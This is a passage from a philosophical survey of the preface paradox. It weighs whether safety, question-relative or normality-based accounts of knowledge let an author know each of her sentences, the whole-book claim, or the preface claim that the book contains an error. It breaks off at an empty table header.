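Relative to "Is s₁ true?", Xin knows s₁, because the true answer has a probability of 0.99 and the false one 0.01. She does not know s₂ relative to this question, because she has not ruled out worlds in which s₁ is true and s₂ is false. But she does know s₂ relative to "Is s₂ true?". Likewise, she knows each of her other true sentences relative to the question of whether that sentence is true.

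She can also know several sentences relative to one question, such as "Are s₁ to s₉ all true?". The ten-to-one rule requires the probability that they are all true to be above 10/11, or about 0.909. Nine independent sentences meet this requirement, since 0.99⁹ is about 0.914, but a tenth lowers the probability to about 0.904, which is too low.

| Probability of each sentence | Most sentences she can know together |
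|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 95 |
| 0.9999 | 953 |

These figures assume that the sentences are independent, which is no longer true after God's news. The probability that 90 particular sentences are all true is then exactly 0.91, so she can know 90 together, but not 91. The news therefore increases the number of sentences she can know together from nine to 90, which fits Hong's claim that it destroys none of her knowledge.

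Hong's rules also explain why Xin cannot find the mistake. To deduce that s₁₀₀₀ is false, she would have to know the other 999 sentences relative to the same question, and there is no such question. Relative to "Which sentence is false?", she has 1,000 possible answers, each with a probability of 0.001, and cannot rule out any of them. But God's news naturally makes people ask that question, and relative to it Xin does not know a single sentence in her book. Hong can say that she still knows each true sentence relative to its own question. While people are discussing the mistake, though, his view has much the same result as the view that she has lost all her knowledge.

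### Rational belief

Hong applies the same idea to Makinson's original puzzle. Most responses deny either that the author may believe the preface claim or that rational beliefs must be consistent, but Hong denies that she may rationally believe every sentence. His rules for justified belief are like his rules for knowledge, except that she compares each answer with the most probable one instead of the true one. She may then believe each sentence relative to some question, but there is no question relative to which she may believe all 1,000. Closure also holds within each question, and she may believe the preface claim relative to "Does the book contain an error?".

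However, her modesty also depends on the question. Suppose that, before any news from God, someone asks exactly which sentences are false. The most probable answer is "none", which is 99 times as probable as any answer on which just one particular sentence is false. But its probability is only 0.00004, so by the second rule she has to add less probable answers until the total passes 10/11. She ends up with every answer on which at most 14 sentences are false, including "none". Relative to this question, she may believe that at least 986 of her sentences are true, but she may not believe any particular sentence or that the book contains an error.

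### What the answer costs

The obvious drawback is that there is no single sense of "know" in which Xin knows her whole list of true sentences, or even a tenth of it. Yet it is useful to say things like "Jill knows a lot about physics" when someone needs a teacher. Hong compares this with "every reporter went to a local bar", which normally means that each reporter went to a bar local to him or her. Similarly, "Jill knows a lot about physics" can mean that, for many truths about physics, Jill knows each relative to the question of whether it is true. On this reading, both that sentence and "Xin knows a lot" are true. But "Xin knows a lot" is false if "knows" has to express the same relation throughout, as it does when we ask what she can deduce.

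This is a reasonable account of how people talk, but it makes Closure less useful. Suppose Anna has two independent premises, each with a probability of 0.95. She knows each relative to its own question, but the probability of both is 0.9025, so she doesn't know both relative to any question. Kyburg, who gave up closure, would also have let her accept each premise but not their conjunction. Hong's advantage over Kyburg is that nobody can truly say, in a single context, that Anna knows each premise but not both. Benton points out that it would be bizarre to go through a book, say of each claim that the author knows it, and then refuse to say that she knows them all. But Benton also notes that a speaker who goes through such a list need not feel any shift of context. Hong has to say that the context changes with every sentence, or that most of what the speaker says is false.

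The ten-to-one ratio is only an illustration, and the results depend on it. If the ratio were 100 to one, Xin would not know any sentence with a probability of 0.99, even relative to its own question.

Hong admits that he has not said what makes one question rather than another relevant in a conversation, or whether safety and reliability help to determine the context or drop out altogether. His rules need some addition, because they mention only probability and truth. If ticket 57 in a 100-ticket lottery will lose, its holder knows that it will, relative to the question "Will ticket 57 lose?", since the odds are 99 to one. Lewis accepted something similar when he said we can know that poor Bill, who spends all his spare cash on gambling, will never be rich.

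The stopped clock is a worse problem. Someone looks at it at noon and believes that it is noon. Her belief is true and, on her evidence, far more than ten times as probable as the alternative, so by Hong's rules she knows it relative to "Is it noon?". She does not know it relative to a more detailed question that distinguishes working clocks from stopped ones, because the true answer to that question is very improbable. But it is hard to believe that she knows the time in any context. Adding a safety condition would correctly imply that she does not know the time, whichever question we ask. It would not help with Xin, since safety gave no reason to deny that she could deduce the mistake. The ten-to-one rule would still have to limit what Xin knows.

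## Whether a high chance of error makes error a close possibility

Hong limits what an author can know at once by the joint probability of her sentences. The safety condition instead requires that she could not easily have been wrong, and philosophers disagree about how this relates to probability. The book of 1,000 independent sentences, each with a 0.99 chance of being true, had a 0.99996 chance of containing an error. Suppose it nevertheless contains none. If an event with such a high chance could easily have happened, the book contains an error in some close world, and the author's belief that the whole book is true is unsafe, as Shaffer holds. But if an event can be very likely without being a close possibility, she may know that the whole book is true, as Williamson holds.

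### The dropped marbles

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio study this connection in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*. An event's objective chance is the probability that the state of the world and the laws of nature give it, regardless of what anyone knows. A dropped marble, like Lasonen-Aarnio's pen, has a tiny chance of passing through the floor. If every outcome with a chance above zero were close, nobody could know that the marble will land on the floor, or much else about the future. So a defender of safety must say that some outcomes are remote even though nothing in the past or the laws rules them out.

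A weaker principle is harder to reject: if a claim has a *high* chance of being true at some time, it is true in some world close at that time. A washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down, and a climb with a high chance of killing the climber is not safe. But even this principle causes problems. Suppose that each marble has a one in a billion chance of passing through the floor, far higher than the real chance.

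1. Five billion people each drop a marble at the same moment, and each believes that his or her own marble will land on the floor.
2. If the marbles are independent, the chance that at least one will pass through the floor is about 0.993.
3. By the principle, at least one marble passes through the floor in some close world.
4. Whoever dropped that marble has a false belief in that world. In the actual world, that person's belief is therefore unsafe and is not knowledge.
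5. Everyone is in the same position, so it would be arbitrary to say that the others know and this person does not.

If instead none of them knows, then whether I know where my marble will land depends on how many strangers are dropping marbles, which is very hard to believe.

This argument doesn't use closure under conjunction. Each person has one belief about one marble, and nobody infers that all the marbles will land. A critic can answer the earlier argument about one person's long conjunctions by rejecting closure, or by limiting how much one person can know at a time, but neither reply answers the argument about the marbles.

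The same argument applies to books. Suppose 1,000 contributors to an anthology each check one sentence, with a 0.01 chance of getting it wrong. None of them reads the other entries or thinks about the anthology as a whole. The chance of at least one error is still 0.99996. By the principle, at least one contributor's belief is unsafe, and nothing distinguishes that contributor from the other 999. Shaffer blames the difficulty of verifying a long book, but no one in this example has tried to verify the whole anthology.

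### Sentences about the past

Most sentences in a history book are about the past, and chances change with time. Before a lottery draw, each ticket has a small chance of winning, but afterwards the winning ticket has a chance of 1 and the rest have a chance of 0. The claim that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 now has a chance of 1, so the principle about high chances gives no reason to think that Anna could easily have been wrong about it. This does not make her belief safe. If close worlds all had to share the actual past, every true belief about the past would be safe, including a lucky guess.

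The relevant chance is therefore that of her checking going wrong. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio imagine someone who has always believed that he would win a lottery, and who has just won it but has not heard the result. He could still easily have been wrong, because before the draw he had a high chance of losing. They change the marbles example in the same way. People drop the marbles at noon, out of sight, and at 12:01 each person believes that one particular marble is on the floor.

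Most slips in checking, though, are like Anna's 1988. They matter only under the broader kind of safety, which also considers false beliefs in other claims. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio are inclined to accept a condition of this kind.

An early risk of error can also stop being relevant. In another of their cases, there was a high chance yesterday that someone would drug me at noon today and that I would hallucinate a tree. But that person has since died, so when I see a real tree at noon, I could not easily be wrong.

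This matters because an author usually checks her sentences one at a time over several years. Before she starts, the chance that she will make a mistake somewhere is 0.99996. When she reaches the last sentence, having got the other 999 right, it is 0.01. If an error is close only when its chance was high a moment earlier, then contributors who all worked on the same afternoon could easily have made a mistake somewhere, while the single author could not easily have made one. It is hard to believe that she knows more because she worked slowly. To avoid this result, we would need a principle that covers the whole time she was working, and Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio admit that plausible principles of this kind are harder to find.

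### If a likely error need not be close

Williamson denies that a high chance of error makes error a close possibility. In *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, he first observes that some of the central difficulties arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge. We ordinarily think that people know many independent things about the future at once, each with a small chance of being false.

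One of his arguments concerns the ordinary meaning of "safe". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers someone who was safe from being shot by X, safe from being shot by Y, safe from being shot by Z, and safe from being shot by anyone else. It seems to follow that this person was safe from being shot. This would not follow if "safe" meant "at small risk", because small risks add up. It does follow if "safe" means "at no risk", where a risk is something that happens in a close world.

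The inference looks valid, but if it is, so is its contrapositive. Suppose that 100 snipers each have an independent 0.01 chance of hitting a man. The chance that at least one hits him is 0.63, and most people would say that he is not safe. If he isn't, Williamson's inference implies that he is unsafe from at least one of the snipers. Someone who thinks that a likely error is a close one can reason the same way about the author and conclude that at least one of her sentences is unsafe.

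Williamson also suggests that a world may be remote because an event in it goes against a trend, even one that is not a strict law. Dropped marbles land on floors, so a world where one passes through the floor is remote. This works less well for books. A misread date goes against the trend that careful authors read dates correctly, but a book of 1,000 sentences without an error goes against the trend among books. Williamson would need to explain why the first trend makes a world remote and the second does not.

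His example of improbable knowledge does not help the author either. Before the draw of a lottery with a million tickets, Suzy decides to use the name "Lucky" for whoever will win. The winner will be John, so "Lucky" refers to him. She knows that Lucky will win, although the chance that John will win is one in a million. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that her belief was never in danger of being false, since she would have used the name for anyone who was going to win. They therefore look at the chance that a belief will turn out true, instead of the chance of the claim itself. Suzy's belief was certain to turn out true, whereas the author's belief in the whole-book claim had a chance of about 0.00004.

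They raise another difficulty for anyone who lets knowledge survive a long series of small risks. Suzy carries out a very long deduction without making a mistake, though she was likely to make one. John cannot follow deductions and believes whatever conclusion he overhears her reach. In every close world he is right exactly when she is, so if her belief is safe, his is too. Yet he seems to know no more than someone who reads an unreliable barometer that happens to be correct. A friend who believes that a book is free of errors only because he overheard the author say so to herself is in a similar position. If the author knows this and the friend does not, something other than safety has to explain the difference.

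The drawback of Williamson's view is that "safe" no longer has much to do with danger, and the comparison with danger was one of the main reasons for thinking that knowledge requires safety.

### If a likely error is close

Anyone who accepts the principle about high chances, and allows no false belief in any close world, has to deny that we know much of what we ordinarily take ourselves to know. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider a rule that all the things anyone knows at a given time must together have a high chance of being true. If "high" means above 0.9, the author could know at most ten of her 1,000 sentences, and nothing determines which ten. Other people's knowledge would count towards the same limit.

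A less drastic option is to let closeness vary from person to person. Worlds in which my marble falls through the floor could then be remote for me, while worlds in which some stranger's marble does are close. The contributors to the anthology, who have one sentence each, would then keep their knowledge. But the single author believes all 1,000 sentences, so she could still know only ten, although she would have known all ten if she had written only a ten-sentence pamphlet. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider giving priority to the beliefs that matter most to a person. I could then know that my friend Bill will live through the night but not know that Fred will, because I don't care about Fred.

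Closeness could also vary from belief to belief. To judge whether the author knows s₄₁₂, we would consider worlds that resemble the actual one in the respects relevant to that belief. The chance of error about s₄₁₂ was only 0.01, so such an error need not be close. The chance of error about the whole-book claim was 0.99996, so that error is close. On this view, she knows each sentence but not the whole-book claim.

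This is Shaffer's verdict. The earlier argument that an unsafe book must contain an unsafe sentence does not apply to it, because a world in which s₄₁₂ is false can be close when we assess her belief in the whole book and remote when we assess her belief in s₄₁₂. Closure under conjunction then fails. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio still regard this as a serious option because the others are so unattractive. It would give Shaffer's solution the support it lacks, but it is a much larger change to the theory of knowledge than he said he was making.

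### Three readings of safety

We can compare versions of the safety condition using the earlier model in which each sentence is false in a different close world. For a flawless book of 1,000 sentences, the model contains the actual world and 1,000 such worlds, all equally close to it.

If safety allows no false belief in any close world, as Williamson and Sosa require, none of the author's beliefs is safe. Williamson would reply that the 1,000 worlds are not close if she is careful.

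A weaker condition requires a belief to be true in most close worlds. Each sentence is true in 1,000 of the 1,001 close worlds, counting the actual one, while the whole-book claim is true only in the actual world. Every sentence is therefore safe and the whole-book claim is not. This again agrees with Shaffer and again means giving up closure. How soon closure fails depends on what "most" means. If it means more than half, she can safely believe the conjunction of any 500 sentences but not of 501. If it means at least 99%, she can safely believe the conjunction of any ten but not of eleven.

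Pritchard is slightly less tolerant, since he allows no errors in the very closest worlds. In the model, the 1,000 worlds are equally close, but not necessarily very close. If they are very close, Pritchard has to agree with Williamson and Sosa that none of the sentences is safe. If they are a little further away, he can say that she knows each sentence.

Pritchard's treatment of lotteries suggests how he might decide. A lottery with 1,001 tickets has the same structure as the model, since each ticket wins in exactly one world. He explains that nobody knows in advance that a ticket will lose, because a world where it wins differs only in how a few balls fall. He considers a world where a newspaper prints a false result further away, because the error would have to get past several editors. The encyclopedia objects that a fault in the typesetting machine might require a smaller change than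 seven balls all falling in the right places. The same doubt arises for an author's mistakes. She could have misread a date if one pen stroke had been fainter, whereas a forged archive would have required a conspiracy.

Tolerance has other problems. Closure can fail even for the two-premise inferences people use to decide what to do. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio also argue that a tolerant condition fails to exclude some lucky beliefs. A pyromaniac believes that a match will light when struck, because matches of that brand always have. This match would not have lit by friction, but a rare burst of radiation lights it as she strikes it. Her belief is true in the actual world and in most close worlds, where the match lights normally, yet she does not seem to know that it will light.

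### How finely to divide "careful checking"

On some versions of safety, a person lacks knowledge if they could easily have formed any false belief by the same method. In the encyclopedia's example, Pat draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. One card says that oranges are fruits, and the next says that America is a province of Australia. Although it is true in every close world that oranges are fruits, Pat does not know this from the first card, because the method could easily have produced a false belief.

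The author's method is careful checking, which we can describe more or less narrowly. The table uses the same model to show which beliefs are safe under each description.

| What counts as one method | Close worlds where it produces a false belief | Safe beliefs if no error is allowed | Safe beliefs if a few errors are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking, for all 1,000 sentences | 1,000 | None | None |
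| Checking one of ten kinds of source, with 100 sentences each | 100 | None | Depends on whether 100 is "a few" |
| Checking one particular source for one sentence | 1 | None | Every sentence, but not the whole-book claim |
| Checking one particular source that is accurate | 0 | Every sentence and the whole-book claim | Every sentence and the whole-book claim |

The broadest description of a belief's basis is too harsh, because a single wrong date in a book would mean that its author knew nothing else in it. Williamson favours the narrowest kind of description. He treats seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different bases. He also distinguishes between learning that someone is married from a ring they always wear and learning it from a ring they wear unreliably, even if the observer can't tell the difference.

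He has a good reason for allowing undetectable differences between methods. Suppose I look at a pencil on a desk and then walk slowly backwards until it is a blur. My eyesight becomes unreliable at some point that I don't notice. If I used one method throughout, my mistakes at the far end of the room would mean that I did not know there was a pencil on the desk when I stood next to it.

For a book, though, defining the author's method to include the accuracy of her sources makes her safe from the very errors her preface warns about. Defining a separate method for each source is more plausible. An author who took 40 population figures from an unreliable almanac, and got one of them wrong, may not know the other 39 but may still know the dates she took from letters. Nobody has a general rule for how much detail to include in a method. The encyclopedia notes that Williamson acknowledges this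 *generality problem*, which also affects theories that define knowledge by reliable methods.

### What "close" could mean

John Hawthorne surveys the ways philosophers explain closeness, according to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*. If closeness is objective chance, knowledge of the past is too easy, because the past has a chance of 1, and knowledge of the future is too hard. The ordinary idea of danger handles tiny chances better, but it counts some beliefs as safe that are not knowledge. For example, someone optimistically believes that a lion in front of him will not attack, unaware that it is glued to the ground. He is in no danger, but he doesn't know that the lion won't attack.

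The phrase "could not easily have been wrong" has the same weakness. For example, a man might dogmatically believe that he will die soon and happen to have a terminal illness without symptoms. He could not easily have been wrong, but he has no good reason for his belief.

Some philosophers, including Pritchard, explain closeness as overall similarity. Sosa described someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute in a tall building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. Pritchard thinks that there is no very similar world in which the bag fails to arrive. Hawthorne replies that, according to physics, tiny differences can have strange large-scale effects, so there may be very similar worlds in which it fails to arrive. If there are, the similarity account implies that the person doesn't know that the bag will arrive, and the same problem arises for an author who relies on thousands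 of documents and memories.

### Normality instead of closeness

Closeness also seems to be symmetric, meaning that if one world is close to another, the second is close to the first. But what a person can rule out is not symmetric. In *Epistemology Normalized*, Goodman and Salow (2022) describe Bjorn, who steps on a cheap scale that reads 175.4 pounds. If he weighs about that much, he learns that he does not weigh 150. But if he weighs 150, he can't tell that he does not weigh 175.4. Goodman and Salow therefore compare how normal situations are. Roughly, a person can rule out situations that are sufficiently less normal than her own, but not those that are at least as normal. Accurate readings are more normal than large errors, so this account gives the right result in both cases.

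They offer two accounts of the preface and have not settled on either. In one, each sentence is a separate respect in which things can be normal or abnormal, and one situation is at least as normal as another only if it is at least as normal in every respect. If 990 of the author's sentences are true in the normal way, she can know all 990 together, although the chance that they would all be true was only about 0.00005. An error elsewhere in the book does not affect this knowledge. The account therefore agrees with Williamson about closure and also covers ordinary books that contain errors.

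Goodman and Salow's framework has an odd consequence for Hong's author, Xin, who learns from God that exactly one of her 1,000 sentences is false. Her evidence then leaves open 1,000 possibilities, each with the error in a different sentence. In this framework, a person can rule out a possibility only if her evidence leaves open a sufficiently more normal one, and none of the 1,000 is more normal than another in every respect. Xin therefore cannot deduce where the mistake is, which is the result Hong wanted. But she also no longer knows any of her sentences, even though the news made each of them more probable.

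The other account develops the theory in Goodman and Salow's *Knowledge from Probability* (2021). It makes normality depend on probability, so people know only what is highly probable on their evidence. How normal a situation is also depends on the question under discussion. For most sentences in the book, there is a context in which the author knows that sentence, but there is no context in which she knows them all. In another context, she knows the preface claim. This is close to Hong's view and has the same drawback, since she cannot combine what she knows in different contexts.

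Carter and Goldstein (2021), in *The Normality of Error*, suggest that an error in any one place can be abnormal even when it is normal for there to be errors somewhere. Their example is a weather station with 100 instruments. Each is normally accurate, but it would be abnormal for all 100 to be accurate at once. In a smaller example, thermometers in two rooms both read 75°F, but both rooms are at 70°F, so the combined error is 10°F. Suppose that this is the normal amount and that an observer can judge the combined error to within 7.5°F. She then knows that it is at least 2.5°F, and so that at least one thermometer is wrong, but she doesn't know which.

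By the same reasoning, an author whose book has the usual number of errors can know the preface claim. If both thermometers were exact, the observer would know that both were nearly right, and likewise the author of a flawless book may know the whole-book claim. Knowledge is closed under conjunction in this model, but justified belief is not, because Carter and Goldstein count a belief as justified when the person cannot rule out that it is knowledge.

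Defenders of these theories still have to decide whether many small departures from what is normal can add up to a large one. Goodman and Salow think they can. They hold, for example, that if someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, we can know that this will not take 1,000 flips, although no single flip landing tails would be very abnormal. Martin Smith thinks heads and tails are equally normal on each flip. Goodman and Salow reply that we could then never learn that a coin was double-headed by seeing it land heads 100 times in a row. Smith has accepted that if the same person won a lottery fifty years running, this would not justify believing that someone had rigged it. An author who learns from her earlier mistakes has reason to side with Goodman and Salow, but this does not settle whether she can know an improbable conjunction.

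It would help settle the matter in Williamson's favour to have an example, from outside the debate about knowledge, of something that had a high chance of happening at the time and yet could not easily have happened. The case of the drugged observer is not such an example, because the chance had disappeared by noon. Shaffer needs a reason to call an error close when we assess the whole book and remote when we assess each sentence. People do talk about repeated risks in this way, calling one parachute jump safe and a career of ten thousand jumps dangerous without thinking that any particular jump was the dangerous one. This way of talking conflicts with the inference about X, Y and Z, which also sounds right, so the ordinary meaning of "safe" cannot decide between Williamson and Shaffer.

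## What a verdict about knowledge tells the author to believe

Even if the safety condition settled which claims an author knows, Makinson's author would still have to decide what to believe. Shaffer may be right that the author doesn't know that everything in her book is true, but her beliefs in the book's sentences are still jointly inconsistent with her belief that at least one of them is false.

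### Two authors with the same evidence

Clara and Dora each write a town history of 1,000 sentences. They use equally good sources and check them with equal care, and each sentence has a 0.99 chance of being true. All of Clara's sentences are true, and we can grant Williamson that she could not easily have been wrong about any of them. Ten of Dora's sentences are false because ten of her sources misled her. As far as either can tell, her evidence is just like the other's.

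If Clara infers that everything in her book is true, her belief is safe, and she may know it. If Dora draws the same inference, her belief is false and so unsafe. But neither author can follow the advice "believe the whole-book claim if you could not easily be wrong about it", because neither can tell whether she is in Clara's position. Only about one in 23,000 authors with this kind of evidence would be. Advice that all these authors can follow has to be the same for all of them, and advising them to believe the whole-book claim would lead nearly all of them to a false belief.

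Williamson would deny that the two authors have the same evidence, since he identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. Clara's evidence would then include all 1,000 of her sentences, and Dora's at most 990. He could say that Clara is justified in believing the whole-book claim and that Dora would have only an excuse for believing it. This may be correct, but Dora would naturally think she was the justified one.

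### From knowledge to rational belief

We can infer what an author may rationally believe from a verdict about what she knows only if some principle connects the two. The most familiar principle is that anyone who knows a claim is justified in believing it. This does not help Shaffer much, because it doesn't apply to claims a person does not know. If the author knows the preface claim, she is justified in believing it, and at least one of her sentences is false. She cannot know the false sentence, but the principle leaves open whether she may believe it.

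In his footnote on rational belief, Shaffer treats the knowledge version as a special case of the belief version, in which the author's rational beliefs amount to knowledge. He thinks something like his solution may work for the belief version too, if safety "or some weakened correlate" of it also governs rational belief. The condition would have to be weaker than safety, because a safe belief is always true. If rational beliefs had to be safe, Dora's ten false beliefs would be irrational, although she checked them as carefully as Clara checked hers.

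Smith gives a different reason for wanting a condition of this kind. He argues that a safety condition on knowledge fits badly with the view that high probability justifies belief. On that view, for example, someone can justifiably believe that her lottery ticket will lose, even though she could easily be wrong. His own condition for justified belief, normic support, replaces close worlds with normal ones.

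### Safety measured from the evidence

In *Knowledge, Justification, and (a Sort of) Safe Belief*, Whiting develops a weaker condition. Ordinary safety is defined in terms of worlds close to the actual one. Whiting instead uses *epistemically possible* worlds, which are those a person cannot rule out by reasoning alone, and measures their closeness to her total evidence. A belief is safe in this sense if it is true in all the nearby epistemically possible worlds in which the evidence for it is true.

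In Whiting's example, Hilary knows that Donald has pressed the nuclear button. Given what she knows about how things generally work, worlds in which a nuclear war follows are closer to her evidence than worlds in which the missiles fail to launch. So she can safely believe that there will be a war, even if a computer fault is about to prevent it. Whiting proposes that justified beliefs must be safe in this sense, and considers whether all such safe beliefs are justified.

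The condition excludes the belief that a particular lottery ticket lost. Miyuki holds one of 1,000 tickets, and the draw has taken place. Worlds in which her ticket won are as close to her evidence as worlds in which any other ticket won, so she is not justified in believing that it lost. She is not justified even if powerful people secretly rigged the draw against her. She would then lose in every world close to the actual one, so ordinary safety would not explain why she doesn't know that she lost.

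Whiting's kind of safety also carries over to conjunctions, for the same reason as Williamson's does. Whiting assumes that evidence is knowledge but allows for other accounts, so we can take Clara and Dora's evidence to be the sources and experience they have in common. They then get the same verdict, which depends on whether worlds containing an error are close to that evidence.

If no nearby world contains an error, each author is justified in believing the whole-book claim and should reject the preface claim, as Pollock and Smith hold. If their experience of past mistakes makes worlds with an error close, and the error could be anywhere, they are not justified in believing any of their sentences.

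Shaffer needs a condition that lets the author believe every sentence but not the whole-book claim. Whiting's condition cannot give that result, for the same reason that an unsafe book must contain an unsafe sentence. A condition that allowed errors in a few nearby worlds could. But Miyuki's ticket loses in 999 of the 1,000 possible draws, so a condition loose enough to give that result would probably also let Miyuki believe that she lost.

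One explanation of the author's modesty, on Whiting's account, is that she may be justified in believing a claim without being justified in believing that she is. Whiting compares this with shopping for milk, where the nearby shops may all have it even if the shops near those shops do not. So an author might be justified in believing that her book is free of errors and still doubt that she has this justification. But this explanation gives her no reason to believe that the book contains errors, as Makinson's author does.

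### Believing only what one knows

Another possible standard for belief is knowledge. Dutant and Littlejohn's *Defeaters as Indicators of Ignorance* holds that we ought to believe a claim if we would thereby know it, and ought not to believe it otherwise. By this standard, Clara ought to believe all her sentences and, if closure holds, the whole-book claim. Dora ought to believe her true sentences, provided she can know them, and drop the ten false ones. Neither author can follow these instructions, because they depend on facts she cannot check.

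Dutant and Littlejohn (2023), in *What is rational belief?*, therefore distinguish what it would be best to believe from what it is rational to believe. They discuss Derek Parfit's example of miners who are all trapped in one of two shafts, with an equal chance of being in either, as flood water approaches. If we cover the right shaft, we save everyone, but if we cover the wrong one, they all die. If we cover neither, one miner dies. It is rational to cover neither, although we know that one of the other options would be better. Similarly, it would be best for Dora to drop exactly the false sentences, but since she cannot identify them, it may be rational to keep them all.

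Their rule is that it is rational for a person to believe a claim if and only if her information makes it sufficiently likely that she can know it. Their argument is like the one about the expected accuracy of beliefs, except that a belief counts as a success only if it is knowledge. They hold that the probability of knowing must be above one half but need not be close to 1. The table compares the standard with the rule for the two authors.

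| Claim | Ought Clara to believe it? | Ought Dora to believe it? | Is it rational for them to believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true sentence in the book | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A false sentence in the book | She has none | No | Yes |
| The whole-book claim | Yes, if closure holds | No | No |
| The preface claim | No | Yes, if she can know it | It depends on their grounds |

Each author can rationally believe each of her sentences, because the probability that she knows it is only a little below 0.99. She can know the whole-book claim only if it is true, so the probability that she knows it is at most 0.00004, and she should not believe it. Under this rule, therefore, rational belief is not closed, even if knowledge is. Suppose that she has a probability of exactly 0.99 of knowing each sentence, independently of the others, and that knowing several sentences always enables her to know their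 conjunction. If the threshold is one half, she may then believe the conjunction of any 68 sentences but not of 69.

The preface claim is harder because a claim can be almost certain without being knowable. On Dutant and Littlejohn's view, the probability of knowing that a lottery ticket will lose is zero. Littlejohn's *Are there counterexamples to the consistency principle?* suggests that purely statistical evidence may not justify believing that a book contains an error. If so, an author who has only multiplied probabilities should believe that there is almost certainly an error, but not that there is one.

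Testimony can give her better grounds. Littlejohn imagines friends who each write an interesting fact in your visitor's book, until the last friend writes that one of the earlier entries is wrong. Rejecting the last entry would be dogmatic, and accepting it while dropping only some of the others would be arbitrary. Littlejohn thinks you may believe all the entries.

An author who relies on the errors in her earlier books has stronger evidence than a calculation, but weaker evidence than a report about the new book. She may still be able to know the preface claim, since people learn a lot from experience. In a book like Clara's or Dora's, the chance of at least four errors is about 0.99, and if the book contains several unrelated errors, her belief in the preface claim is probably safe. The belief could still fall short of knowledge for some other reason.

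Littlejohn also offers a way to tell belief from mere confidence. Someone can *fear* that a dog is in the yard while only suspecting that it is, but to be *upset* that it is there, they must believe it. By this test, an author who has only calculated that her book probably contains an error can fear that it does. If a reliable reader tells her that it does, she can be upset that it does, even before she learns where the error is.

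### Whether to keep the inconsistent beliefs

On this account, an author with good grounds for the preface claim may rationally believe it together with all her sentences. Dutant and Littlejohn defend this with an example in which you and nine friends each answer 200 quiz questions on a wide range of topics. You learn that nine of the ten sets of answers contain ten mistakes each and that the other set has none. Your expected number of mistakes is nine, and each of your answers has a 0.955 probability of being right. Dutant and Littlejohn think you would rather keep your beliefs than give up all of them, including the belief that Sacramento is the capital of California.

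Suppose instead you learn that exactly one of your answers is wrong. Each answer now has a 0.995 probability of being right. If it was reasonable to keep your beliefs when you expected nine mistakes, it should be reasonable to keep them now that there is only one, even though you now know that they are not all true.

A defender of consistency can reply that learning of a definite mistake differs in kind from merely expecting some mistakes. Dutant and Littlejohn do not see why the difference should matter so much. Their argument will not persuade someone who thinks that beliefs must be usable together as premises, but it shows how much she has to give up. If all 200 answers are equally well supported, she must stop believing that Sacramento is the capital of California after getting news that makes that belief more probable.

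Under this rule, it is still irrational for someone to believe a claim while also believing that she does not know it. For both beliefs to be rational, she would have to be more likely than not to know the claim, and also more likely than not to know that she doesn't know it. Only truths can be known, so the second condition makes it more likely than not that she doesn't know the claim, which contradicts the first. Dora may believe both s₄₁₂ and that her book contains some sentence she does not know, but she may not believe both s₄₁₂ and that she does not know s₄₁₂.

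The rule does not combine well with Williamson's account of evidence. If the author knows all but one of her sentences and learns that exactly one is false, that account gives the false one a probability of 0, as in the 100 letters example in *Rational Inconsistency Against Infallibilism*. The rule would then require her to give up the false sentence, although she cannot tell which one it is. Dutant and Littlejohn leave open how evidence is related to knowledge, but they see independent reasons to look for an account on which a person can know a claim whose probability is below 1. Their answer to the preface depends on such an account.

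### Knowledge that is unreasonable to have

The table implies that if Clara's sentences are safe and closure holds, she can come to know the whole-book claim by inferring it, even though it is not rational for her to believe it. Dutant and Littlejohn accept that this can happen. They describe Alice, who insists that she knows little history but, after much prodding, correctly answers that William the Conqueror landed in 1066. She may have known the date even though she had good reason to think that she did not. In another example, Alice looks up marsupials in an old edition of an encyclopedia when a corrected edition is beside her. She learns something true but takes a needless risk.

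In *Knowledge exclusion and the rationality of belief*, Donahue (2019) argues that someone can know a claim while also believing its negation. He defends this with a case in which a person's contradictory beliefs about a claim are themselves decisive evidence for it. In Donahue's treatment of the preface, as Hong reports it, the author knows every claim in her book, deduces that they are all true, and so knows that too. But she has found errors in all her earlier books, which justifies her in believing that the new book also contains an error.

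This goes further than Williamson's improbable knowing. In Williamson's case, the whole-book claim is certain on the author's evidence, and only her *knowing* it is improbable. In Donahue's case, the author's total evidence supports the negation of what she knows. Hong notes that Donahue must therefore deny that knowledge requires justified belief.

Donahue draws on *Unreasonable knowledge*, in which Lasonen-Aarnio (2010) argues that philosophers who reject a traditional justification condition on knowledge should take seriously the view that people can keep their knowledge despite strong misleading evidence. Suppose I see a red wall, and a usually reliable friend wrongly tells me that I have taken a drug that makes white walls look red. If I ignore the friend, my belief about the wall may be as safe as before. But someone who habitually ignores such warnings will often be wrong, because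 most of them are correct.

Donahue uses the same idea to explain why Clara should not believe the whole-book claim. If she does, she shows a tendency to conjoin long lists of claims she seems to know. People often cannot tell whether they know a claim or only seem to, so this tendency usually leads to false beliefs. Clara and Dora would be equally unreasonable to believe that their books were free of errors, although Clara's belief would be knowledge.

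Hong objects that this makes knowledge too easy to get. Suppose Jack believes that the number of stars is odd because he likes odd numbers, and happens to be right. Jack plainly does not know this. But if Donahue's explanation is available, someone could insist that Jack does know it and is merely blameworthy for how he formed the belief. Donahue might reply that the author has deduced her conclusion from known premises, whereas Jack has no evidence. Hong answers that having some evidence is not enough, since Jack still would not know that the number is odd if he had read it in an unreliable newspaper.

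The safety condition gives Donahue a better reply than this. Jack could easily have been wrong, because there could easily have been one star more or fewer, and he would still have believed the number was odd. Clara could not easily have been wrong about any of her sentences. But this reply depends on Williamson's claim that an error can be very likely without being close. Jack's belief had about an even chance of being true, and the whole-book claim had a chance of only 0.00004. Anyone who thinks a likely error is a close one will conclude that Clara knows no more about her whole book than Jack knows about the stars.

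### What she may write in her preface

An author writes sincerely if she believes what she writes. The table shows which of two statements she may sincerely and reasonably write.

| View | "There are errors in this book" | "Everything in this book is true" |
|---|---|---|
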